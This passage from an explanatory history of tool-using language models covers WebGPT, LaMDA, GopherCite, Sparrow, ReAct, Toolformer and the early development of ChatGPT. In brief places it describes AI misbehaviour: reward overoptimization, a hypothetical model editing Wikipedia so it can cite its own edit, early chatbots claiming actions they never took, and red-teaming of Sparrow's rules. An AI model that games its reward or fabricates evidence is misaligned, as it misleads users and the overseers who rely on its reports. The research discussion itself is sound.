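Much of GPT-3's score came from answers such as "I have no comment", which count as true. Only about a third of GPT-3's informative answers were true, compared with about two thirds of WebGPT's (if all of WebGPT's false answers count as informative). The share of answers that were both true and informative also rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3. Nakano and colleagues attributed the improvement to better sources, because Bing filters its results and the labelers' instructions favored reliable pages.

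Two details of the test affect the comparison. Lin and colleagues tried many of their questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, so the remaining questions are especially hard for GPT-3. WebGPT shares these weaknesses to some extent because it is built on the same model. The short answer format also slightly hurt WebGPT. The WebGPT researchers cut its answers to 50 tokens and removed any unfinished sentence at the end, which left about 3% of answers empty. These counted as true but uninformative.

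### Trivia with and without the browser

TruthfulQA compares a model that has a browser and human feedback with one that has neither. An experiment on TriviaQA comes closer to measuring the effect of the browser alone. Nakano and colleagues had the largest behavior-cloned model research each question and write its usual long answer, without best-of-n sampling. They then fine-tuned a separate GPT-3 model on 256 questions to extract a short answer from this text. It got 69.5% right. A GPT-3 model that they fine-tuned in the same way, but without WebGPT's text, got 58.7%. (The 71.2% that Brown and colleagues had reported for GPT-3 comes from a different set of TriviaQA questions.)

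Some of TriviaQA's test questions or their answers also appear in its training data. On questions without this overlap, WebGPT's text raised accuracy from 39.0% to 52.4%, a slightly larger gain than on the full set. This is consistent with browsing helping most with facts that the model is less likely to have memorized.

### Separating the browser from the feedback

The main comparisons differ in what they hold constant.

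| Comparison | Browser differs | Human comparisons differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with and without the cloned model's text, on TriviaQA | Yes | No | 69.5% against 58.7% correct |
| Best-of-64 against the cloned model, on ELI5 | No | Yes | Preferred 68% of the time |
| Reinforcement learning against the cloned model, on ELI5 | No | Yes | Preferred 58% of the time |
| WebGPT against GPT-3, on TruthfulQA | Yes | Yes | 54% against 21% true and informative |

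Even the first row does not isolate the effect of browsing, because the cloned model had also learned from demonstrations how to research a question. In the second row, best-of-64 used 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. But the gain still depends on human feedback, because choosing among the attempts required the reward model.

WebGPT's results can't show whether human feedback helps more when a model can look things up. That would require comparing four models on the same questions: one with neither browsing nor feedback, one with only browsing, one with only feedback, and one with both. The feedback-only model is missing, and it would have been hard to build with the same procedure because WebGPT's labelers judged claims by the quotes that came with them.

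Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test with WebGLM, a 10-billion-parameter system built at Tsinghua University. It searches once, selects five paragraphs and writes several answers from them. A scorer trained on votes from online forums then picks the best one. Human evaluators rated correctness from 0 to 3. Answers scored 1.98 without the paragraphs, 2.76 with them, and 2.81 when the scorer was added, so retrieval made far more difference than the scorer. However, the model had learned to write from references, so removing them put it at a disadvantage, and forum votes are a cruder signal than WebGPT's comparisons.

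In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave WebGLM and a later GPT-3 model the quotes that the largest WebGPT had collected. Both wrote answers about as correct as WebGPT's own, and all three scored between 2.88 and 2.89 for correctness. WebGPT cited its sources more accurately but wrote less fluently and repeated itself more. Much of the quality of WebGPT's answers therefore seems to have come from finding good passages.

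WebGPT may have been better than its demonstrators at finding passages that contained enough information for an answer. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, checked the passages for 20 ELI5 questions. WebGPT's passages were sufficient in 85% of cases, the demonstrators' in 50%, and those from a single Bing search in 45%. The sample is very small, but the result fits with WebGPT's 56% score against the demonstrators. Best-of-64 may explain part of this advantage, because the reward model selects among complete research sessions, each with its own set of quotes.

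Training also affected how closely WebGPT kept to its sources. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a much smaller openly available model, the same passages WebGPT had used. The passages fully supported 95% of WebGPT's sentences, 85% of GPT-3.5's and 61% of Alpaca's. Unlike WebGPT, neither model had been trained specifically to answer from retrieved passages.

*WebCPM* (Qin, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese project, relied on imitation without any human comparisons of answers. It built a browser similar to WebGPT's, collected 5,500 questions with human searches and answers, and trained models with up to 10 billion parameters to copy them. Evaluators preferred the system's answers to human ones 19% of the time and called them equal another 13.5% of the time, which gives about 26% if ties count as half, as in WebGPT's tests. This figure fell to about 17% when the system wrote from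 the results of a single search for the original question, and rose to about 31% when it wrote from facts that people had collected. Browsing in several steps therefore helped, but the system remained well behind people even when it wrote from human research. The lack of human feedback is only one possible reason, because the model was also much smaller than the largest WebGPT.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

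The preference formula from the summarization work can turn the ELI5 results into differences in reward. If people prefer one system's answers with probability p, the difference is

r₁ − r₂ = ln [p / (1 − p)]

The 68% preference for best-of-64 over the cloned model is 0.75 in log-odds, and the 58% preference for reinforcement learning is 0.32. Best-of-64 therefore gained more than twice as much while staying much closer to the cloned model, with a KL divergence of about 3.2, compared with about 12 for reinforcement learning.

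The same formula gives a rough estimate of how the cloned model would have done against the demonstrators. The best-of-64 model's 56% win rate against them corresponds to a lead of 0.24. If it also led the cloned model by 0.75, the cloned model was about 0.51 behind the demonstrators and would have won about 37% of the time. Combining separate tests is imprecise, but the estimate makes it unlikely that WebGPT beat its demonstrators just by imitating them more consistently.

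Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons why best-of-n did better than reinforcement learning. One is that best-of-n had 64 attempts at each question. The reward model had also trained mainly on answers from cloned models and best-of-n sampling, so its scores may have been less reliable for the unfamiliar answers that reinforcement learning produced, which would have made overoptimization easier. Finally, reinforcement learning has many settings that need tuning, while best-of-n has almost none.

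Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement learning model brought little further improvement. Both methods optimize the same reward model's score, so they exploit the same errors in that model. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's outputs less varied, and choosing the best of 64 answers gains little if they all draw on similar pages and make similar points.

At first, reinforcement learning had a much larger lead over the cloned model. The researchers closed much of the gap by tuning the cloned model's number of passes through the demonstrations and its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They warned that if they had not tuned this baseline well, they would have credited reinforcement learning with improvements that were available without it.

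### More data or larger models

The researchers again used their second reward model's scores to measure the effect of more data and larger models. These scores matched human preferences well, except for models trained with reinforcement learning.

| What the researchers doubled | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Policy's score rose by 0.13 |
| Parameters of the policy | Policy's score rose by 0.09 |
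| Comparisons | Reward model's accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points |
| Parameters of the reward model | Reward model's accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points |

A gain of 0.13 means that people would prefer the new model's answers about 53% of the time. The largest WebGPT model has about 230 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is almost eight doublings. At a gain of 0.09 per doubling, that adds up to about 0.7, nearly as much as the largest model gained from best-of-64. To gain 0.75 from demonstrations alone, the researchers would have needed more than 300,000 of them, assuming the trend held far beyond the 6,209 they had. At 15 minutes each, the demonstrations would have taken about 85,000 hours.

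Doubling the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data improved its accuracy about as much as making the model more than 20 times as large. This figure is approximate because the trends for model size were noisier than those for data.

Best-of-n requires no additional data collection, but it uses more computation for every answer. Liu and colleagues estimated from the published sessions that the 175-billion-parameter model would take about 52 seconds to browse for a single attempt, averaging about four searches and seven link clicks. WebGLM's search took about five seconds. Running 64 attempts in parallel could limit the waiting time but would not reduce the total computation.

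### Errors and unreliable sources

On ELI5 questions, WebGPT's false statements were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources rather than wild inventions. Nakano and colleagues believed it hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because labelers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations of preferences from their specialists and 50 from WebGPT's labelers, and found that the specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the labelers only 20. The labelers more often mentioned whether an answer was concise or specific, which is easier to judge without knowing the subject.

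WebGPT did worse on questions unlike those in its training data. One TruthfulQA question asks whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. GPT-3's answer was that it had no comment. WebGPT relied on a poor source, and its answer began with the claim that thought alone can make a wish come true. The researchers suspected that training on ELI5 had not prepared the model for questions that lead to unreliable pages. They suggested training it on deliberately misleading questions and paying close attention to how labelers judge sources.

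The model also usually accepted the assumptions in a question. The researchers saw this as an early sign of the one-sided quoting that their training rewarded. There is often a page that supports a false assumption.

To study this, the researchers chose ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions and wrote three questions about each: one skeptical, one neutral and one that assumed the false belief was true. About Walt Disney, for example, they asked whether he could really be reanimated, where his body is, and when he will be reanimated. All three WebGPT models answered the 60 questions. The researchers counted an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

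Questions that took a false belief for granted tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but with only 20 questions of each kind, this result is only suggestive. All three models, especially the larger ones, rejected the belief more often than they endorsed it, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on whether they endorsed or rejected it. OpenAI said in its announcement that the model tends to reinforce users' existing beliefs, which is a stronger claim than this experiment supports.

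Nakano and colleagues proposed debate to remedy one-sided quoting but did not test it with WebGPT. One of their 60 questions is how many carrots a person should eat to see in the dark. A labeler judging a debate on this question would see evidence for and against carrots having this effect.

A model with more access to the web could create its own evidence. If WebGPT had been able to fill in forms, for example, it could have edited Wikipedia and then quoted the edit. Reinforcement learning would probably reward a model that discovered this by chance, even if no demonstrator had done it. The researchers considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low, because it could only send searches and follow existing links, but they wanted stronger proof of safety before more capable models got access to the web.

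### What a wedding looks like

Other assumptions came from the model rather than the question. The researchers asked the largest cloned model "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture (one Vietnamese, one Indian and two Croatian). Eight answers included a caveat that there is no standard wedding, but seven of those still included details typical of Western weddings. The model also often assumed that a couple is a man and a woman.

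Best-of-64 would not have corrected this. The highest-reward answer said that there is no typical *American* wedding, which still assumes an American setting. When the researchers asked specifically about Vietnamese weddings, the model usually described them, so it could find the information but did not use it for the general question. The researchers listed GPT-3's training data, the search results, the contractors' views and their own views as possible causes, but one question is not enough to separate their effects.

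### Citations and trust

Nakano and colleagues warned that citations made WebGPT's answers look more authoritative than GPT-3's, even though WebGPT still made basic errors. People already tend to rely too much on automated systems, and seeing a numbered source may discourage them from checking further. The harm from these errors depends on how often they occur and how often users believe them. The researchers measured only how often they occur, using a few sets of questions.

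## LaMDA, GopherCite, Sparrow, ReAct and Toolformer: other early ways to give a model tools

WebGPT was one of several projects that connected language models to outside software at about the same time. Google published LaMDA in January 2022, and its sister company DeepMind published GopherCite in March and Sparrow in September. ReAct, from Princeton and Google, followed in October, and Meta's Toolformer in February 2023. Each project had to choose a tool, teach the model to call it, and find some signal that a call had helped. WebGPT's signal came from people who compared finished answers, while the other projects looked for signals that were easier to collect or more specific. ReAct and Toolformer needed no human work on tool use beyond a few examples in a prompt.

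### LaMDA: a draft first, then a search

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 137 billion parameters and three tools: a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model first drafts a reply without using the tools. It then writes a line that begins with either "TS", for toolset, or "User". The software sends a "TS" line to all three tools, so the model doesn't have to pick one, and gives the model whatever they return. If the line is a question about a tennis player's age, for example, the calculator returns nothing because it can't parse the question. A "User" line goes to the person as the final reply.

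In one conversation, a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft said she had inspired the painter Miró, but he had stopped working before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched for the two names, repeated the query to get the next result, and found nothing to support the claim. Its final reply said instead that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and included a link.

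WebGPT works in the opposite order, collecting quotes before it writes. Thoppilan and colleagues preferred to have the model correct a finished draft because they could then train it to use sources without it losing what it had learned about writing safe and interesting replies.

To create the training data, labelers talked to LaMDA or read its earlier conversations. Whenever the model made a claim that needed checking, they researched it with the same three tools and rewrote the reply. Supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 dialogue turns taught the model to reproduce the queries and the corrections. For another 9,000 turns, labelers marked whether the model's own queries and corrections were right, and these labels helped rank its outputs. LaMDA used no reinforcement learning.

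The main test of factual accuracy used 784 replies, each judged by three labelers. Among replies that make factual claims, groundedness is the share supported by a known source. It was 57.9% for the base model, 67.9% after fine-tuning for quality and safety, and 73.2% after training with tools. About two thirds of the improvement came before the model had any tools.

That comparison understates the tools' effect, because the model also began to make more factual claims. Among all replies, including those with no factual content, the share with supported information rose from 50.5% to 62.3% in the tool stage. Dividing these figures by the groundedness scores gives the share of replies that made factual claims, which rose from about 74% to 85%.

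A tool also helps only if the model sends it the right input. LaMDA correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. But when a user asked how many apples were left after giving 18,371 of 184,624 to Ben, it answered 164,292 (the correct number is 166,253). When the user rephrased the question, it answered "6 apples" and cited a homework website.

### GopherCite: quotes without learning to search

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a fine-tuned version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The software sends the user's question to Google unchanged, and the model is not trained to search. GopherCite then reads long passages from the results and writes an answer followed by a quotation. While the model writes the quotation, the software can restrict it to words that continue an exact passage from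 the page, which prevents made-up quotations.

WebGPT and LaMDA started from human demonstrations. Menick and colleagues instead put a few examples in a prompt and had Gopher write tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Labelers picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 of these became the supervised fine-tuning data. This worked because prompted models were by then good enough to supply the candidate answers.

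Labelers compared two answers at a time. They judged whether each was a plausible reply and whether its quote was enough to convince them that all of it was true, then chose the better answer. A reward model trained on 33,242 such pairs learned to predict both the choice and whether an answer was plausible and supported. The researchers used its scores for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning with the A2C algorithm instead of PPO.

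They tested the system on 115 short factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 questions from ELI5. The table shows the percentage of answers that labelers found both plausible and supported.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
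| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5 | – |

When the model generated only one answer, reinforcement learning raised scores by about ten points on both question sets. On Natural Questions, this advantage disappeared when the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, much as Nakano and colleagues had found with WebGPT. Menick and colleagues also suspected that the answers had become less varied. On ELI5, combining reinforcement learning with selection by the reward model gave the best result. The margins of error are six to eight points, so it is uncertain on both sets whether reinforcement learning made a difference once the reward model selected the answer.

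GopherCite also used the reward model to decide when to decline, replying "I don't know" if even its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only the 70% of questions whose answers scored highest, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported. A developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

Menick and colleagues then showed that a supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, labelers found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative, about the same as for Gopher without sources (21.2%). Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

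These errors arise partly because the system must quote a source. Hardly any page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of the correct answer. WebGPT scored much better on this test (54%), probably partly because its labelers paid attention to sources, whereas GopherCite's developers passed on whatever Google returned.

### Sparrow: search queries and rules

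Sparrow could hold a conversation and write its own search queries. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) built it from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. When Sparrow wrote a query, the software sent it to Google and added a fragment of a result, up to about 500 characters, to the conversation. The user saw the fragment next to the reply.

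At first, a prompt was enough to get the model to search. Labelers then read unfinished conversations with four possible replies, two written with a search and two without, and chose the best. Their choice reflected whether a search was appropriate, what it had found and how the model had used it. In reinforcement learning, each query was a separate episode. The preference reward model scored the query before the software ran it, so the score was a prediction of whether the query was good and did not depend on the search results.

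Sparrow also had 23 rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. Labelers tried to talk the model into breaking one rule and then reported whether it had. Glaese and colleagues used these conversations to train a second reward model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Specific rules made the labelers' judgments more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, labelers' agreement was 0.53 when they judged specific harms and 0.37 when they judged whether a conversation was harmful in general.

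For its best results, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four with search results and four without, and kept the one with the highest value of

σ(r − r̄) · (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's preference score, r̄ is the average preference score, and p_i is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. The second factor is a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of a single violation. Suppose a reply scores 1 point above average, has a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules, and is almost certain to break the last one (p = 0.01). Its combined score is 0.73 × 0.81 = 0.59. A reply of average quality that is 99% likely to follow each rule gets 0.50, so the rule-breaking reply would rank higher.

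The main evaluation measured helpfulness and rule-breaking separately. On turns that called for facts, labelers judged 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence to be plausible and supported. A prompted Chinchilla that always searched reached 61%, and the supervised model with best-of-8 sampling reached 76%, so reinforcement learning improved this score only slightly. Sparrow's decisions about whether a reply needed evidence matched the labelers' more than 90% of the time. When labelers tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations.

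Search made some rules harder to follow. Sparrow improved little or not at all on the rules against medical advice and stereotypes, partly because it often found web pages that supported such replies. The researchers had also collected less data on these rules because they wanted to protect labelers from upsetting material.

In a smaller check of 100 conversations, the researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true. The people in the conversations rated Sparrow trustworthy in 69% of cases, compared with 54% for a version of Chinchilla that never searched.

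### ReAct: reasoning between actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) taught PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to use tools by putting up to six worked examples in the prompt, without changing its parameters. The examples alternated between "thoughts", in which the writer reasons about what to do next, and actions that the software carries out. For questions, the actions were *search*, which returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page; *lookup*, which finds the next sentence containing a given string; and *finish*, which submits an answer.

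The table condenses one of the examples that people wrote for the prompt. The question is about the Colorado orogeny, an ancient episode of mountain building, and asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into.

| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation. | search[Colorado orogeny] | A general description |
| The eastern sector isn't mentioned. | lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains. |
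| Now find the elevation of the High Plains. | search[High Plains] | The name can mean two regions. |
| The one in the United States is needed. | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| That answers the question. | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

A thought adds text to the context from which the model predicts its next action, but has no effect outside the model. WebGPT had no comparable place to write down a plan while browsing. Yao and colleagues tested the value of the thoughts by deleting them from the same examples. They said the resulting prompt loosely resembled how WebGPT worked.

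The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER questions are about whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.

| Examples in the prompt contain | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning, then answers | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Reasoning and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

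Thoughts helped on both tests, but on HotpotQA the model still did slightly worse with Wikipedia than from memory. To find out why, the researchers read 200 of the model's attempts. Made-up facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned and for none of ReAct's. But 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, and 47% came from faulty reasoning, including repeating the same step. Because the two methods failed in different ways, combining them worked better than using either alone. When ReAct found no answer within seven steps, the researchers had the model reason from memory 21 times and took the most common answer, which raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%.

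The gains were larger on tasks that consist mostly of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts and 37% for an earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. On a simulated shopping site, ReAct bought a suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% without thoughts and 60% for expert shoppers.

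*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for such results. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the test task, not on alternating reasoning with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the outcome. The original ALFWorld prompts did contain examples of the same type of chore as the test. But this similarity can't explain the whole gap between 71% and 45%, because the prompts without thoughts were built from the same examples. The criticism is stronger as a warning that the method may not work on unfamiliar tasks.

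### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help prediction

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary text as the training signal for tool use. The researchers worked with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator. Prompted with a few examples, GPT-J inserted possible tool calls into a large collection of web pages. The software ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following text easier to predict. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the remaining calls included.

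To score a call at position i, the software computes the model's loss on the next five tokens:

L(z) = −Σ w_t log p(x_{i+t} | z, x₁, …, x_{i+t−1}), for t = 0 to 4

This is the negative of the log-likelihood on which GPT-3 was trained, with weights w_t of 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15, so that the nearest tokens count most. The extra text z goes in front of the passage. It can be empty, contain the call alone, or contain the call with its result. The software keeps the call if

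min[ L(empty), L(call) ] − L(call and result) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator.

One page contained a sentence on the length of the Nile. Just before the number, GPT-J inserted a question asking for the river's approximate length, and the question-answering system returned 6,853 km, the figure on the page. The call scored 2.08. For example, losses of 2.50 with no call, 2.30 with the question alone and 0.22 with the result would give this score, since 2.30 − 0.22 = 2.08. This score means that the result made the next few tokens about eight times as probable, as a weighted geometric average. The minimum includes L(call), the loss with the question alone, so that a call is kept only if its result helps. If the question had already contained the number, L(call) would also have been low and the software would have discarded the call.

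Another page mentioned "85 patients (23%)", and GPT-J used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The result, 3.70, was unrelated to the text that followed, and the call scored −0.02. The filter is less reliable when the page is wrong, because it favors results that agree with the page and so rejects correct ones. It is also wasteful, because more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

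Toolformer did best on questions that a single tool call could answer. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, it got 40.4% right, compared with 14.8% when the researchers blocked its calls and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large. On TriviaQA, where it could search Wikipedia but not use the question-answering system, it scored 48.8% with tools and 46.7% without them, while GPT-3 scored 65.9%. Schick and colleagues blamed the simple search engine and the model's inability to rephrase a query or look through several results. Toolformer's training pages contained no examples of either, because GPT-J had generated each call independently of the others.

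The model also rarely called a tool when it followed the usual rule of choosing the most probable token. It made a call for only 8.5% of the questions in another set, WebQuestions, and answered 19.3% of the set correctly. The researchers then let a call begin whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most probable tokens. With this change, Toolformer made a call for every question, and its score rose to 26.3%.

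### Which approach lasted

| System | Tools | How the model learned to call them | Sign that a call had helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Text browser with Bing | Human demonstrations, then reinforcement learning in some versions | People preferred the finished answer |
| LaMDA | Search, calculator, translator | Fine-tuning on dialogues that people had corrected | A person had made a similar query to correct a reply |
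| GopherCite | Google Search | It didn't, because the software searched for the user's question | People found the answer plausible and supported, and preferred it |
| Sparrow | Google Search | A prompt, fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | People preferred the reply to others with and without a search |
| ReAct | Wikipedia, a text game, a shopping site | Up to six examples in a prompt | No training signal; the model read each result before its next step |
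| Toolformer | Question answering, search, calculator, calendar, translator | Fine-tuning on its own filtered calls | The following text became easier to predict |

ReAct's loop of thought, action and result spread widely. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026), a paper on malicious AI models, describes it as a powerful way to build agents that use search engines or run code. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on industrial 3D printing, calls it a general paradigm. Researchers also kept working on models that, like Toolformer, learn from their own tool calls, as in *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025).

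Yao and colleagues also trained models to follow the ReAct loop, rather than only prompting them to. They fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 ReAct sessions that the large model had generated, using only sessions whose final answer matched the answer key, which a computer can check. On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model then beat every prompting method they tried with the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method they tried with the full-size PaLM. They suggested adding reinforcement learning, as developers of browsing agents did in 2025 and 2026.

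## ChatGPT: from a browsing project to a chat assistant

ChatGPT began as the next version of WebGPT, although it had no browser when OpenAI released it in November 2022. WebGPT answered one question at a time. Schulman told Patel in 2024 that, after finishing the first version, his team decided its successor should hold conversations, because people often want to ask follow-up questions and a model should sometimes ask one itself if the request is ambiguous.

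The team built the new assistant on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. The model was good at code as well as language, and the researchers were soon excited about using it to help programmers. Google already had chatbots such as LaMDA, but Schulman thought they were mainly for fun, like playing a character, and not for practical work like reorganizing a program.

Browsing was one of the assistant's features for part of 2022. The team later played it down because the model already knew so much that browsing "wasn't the most interesting thing about it". OpenAI brought browsing back in 2023.

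In August 2022, OpenAI finished training GPT-4. The company's main reinforcement learning effort was still on the instruction-following models it sold through its API, and researchers used the same methods for the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. These versions sometimes gave amazing answers, but also hallucinated and occasionally produced what Schulman called "pretty unhinged outputs". He said people forgot about chat for a while in the excitement. The team later combined the chat and instruction data to get the strengths of both.

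### What other participants remember

Schulman was recalling events from about two years earlier. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023), a journalist at MIT Technology Review, had interviewed him and three colleagues only three months after the release. Nobody mentions WebGPT or browsing in the published interview. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said the team had used a method similar to InstructGPT's, added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit". Leike said OpenAI had merged all the human judgments into one training run.

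This agrees with Schulman's account of the combined data but makes ChatGPT sound more like a variation on InstructGPT. The two accounts are compatible if Schulman was describing where the project came from and his colleagues were describing the finished model. The acknowledgments in OpenAI's launch post support Schulman's version. The first five names include Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who had both worked on WebGPT, and Jacob Menick, the first author of the GopherCite paper. Ouyang, Lowe and Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT, are listed further down.

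In Heaven's article, Fedus said that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, but the InstructGPT models in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues came from GPT-3. He probably meant OpenAI's later instruction-following models, which it built on GPT-3.5.

OpenAI had modest expectations for ChatGPT, which it called a research preview. Willison (2023) quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

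### The training that OpenAI disclosed

ChatGPT's training followed the same three steps as InstructGPT's. For the demonstrations, labelers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could use replies suggested by a model as a starting point. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue. The request for a sentence using "serendipity", for instance, would become a user's message, and the labeler's sentence would become the assistant's reply.

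For the comparisons, OpenAI used conversations between labelers and the chatbot. It picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked labelers to rank them. Labelers could therefore judge each reply in the context of the conversation. For example, if a user asks for a sentence about serendipity and then writes "shorter, please", a labeler needs to see the earlier messages to tell which of two replies is better.

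OpenAI trained reward models on these rankings, fine-tuned the policy against them with PPO, and repeated the process several times. Schulman told Patel that repetition mattered. He thought an outsider who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT, but one round of training on human-written conversations would not have been enough, because a model has trouble matching even very good text perfectly. Without reinforcement learning, he thought, a developer would need several rounds in which people edited the model's replies and the model trained on the edited versions.

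OpenAI has never disclosed how many conversations or rankings it collected for ChatGPT, what share of the data was dialogue, how many labelers it employed, how large the model was or how many rounds it ran. Without figures like those published for InstructGPT, outsiders cannot tell how much of ChatGPT's improvement came from more data, better data or the new format. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* argues that more openness would help outsiders hold companies accountable and help safety researchers track progress on RLHF's problems.

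### Why chat was easier for labelers

Schulman described the task of the earlier instruction-following models as "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way". He thought this task was poorly defined for both labelers and the model. Someone who typed a heading and two baby names might want a third name, a longer list or advice on choosing. In a conversation, the labeler only has to decide how a helpful assistant would reply, and people have an intuitive idea of what such an assistant is like. Schulman said this gave the model a more coherent personality and made it easier to reliably get sensible behavior.

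Schulman also said that the chat models were much more accurate about their own limitations. Early versions would claim to have sent an email or called an Uber, because a helpful assistant might do that. The team added some examples in which the assistant explains that it can't do such things. Schulman thought there were about 30. Even though these were mixed in with all the other data, the model stopped making such claims, including claims about abilities that the examples did not mention.

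OpenAI has not published an experiment on this, and the examples may not be the only cause. Leike told Heaven that the assistant was also supposed to make clear that it was an AI and not claim abilities it lacked, and labelers ranked replies partly on these criteria. The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged because labelers ranked replies containing it highly, though nobody had explicitly put it into the training.

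### The limitations listed at launch

OpenAI listed five kinds of problems when it released ChatGPT.

- **False answers.** ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect or nonsensical answers.
- **Sensitivity to wording.** It could say that it did not know an answer and then give the correct one when the user rephrased the question slightly.
- **Wordiness.** It wrote too much and overused certain phrases, including the one about being a language model trained by OpenAI.
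- **Guessing.** It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.
- **Harmful and biased replies.** It sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias.

OpenAI gave three reasons false answers were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Supervised fine-tuning could also mislead the model, because the best answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the labeler knows. WebGPT's labelers could check claims against quotes, but a chatbot without a browser has no quotes to show them.

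OpenAI attributed the wordiness partly to labelers' preference for longer answers and partly to overoptimization. When training keeps rewarding a phrase that is only slightly preferred, the model can come to overuse it.

The samples in the same post show both progress and some of these problems. When a user asked about Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then imagined what might have surprised him if he had come. In another sample, a user pasted in code that did not work. ChatGPT first asked for more information, as the team had hoped a conversational model would. It then suggested that the program never closed a channel, although the user's code contains an instruction to close it.

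Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest concern before the release was the model's tendency to make things up. In limited tests, ChatGPT seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other available models, so the team went ahead. He later thought OpenAI had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics and could have made better decisions when collecting the data.

### Anthropic's assistant, seven months earlier

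Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, already had a chat assistant trained with RLHF. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues described it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in far more detail than OpenAI gave for ChatGPT. They also chose conversation because it is familiar. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules.

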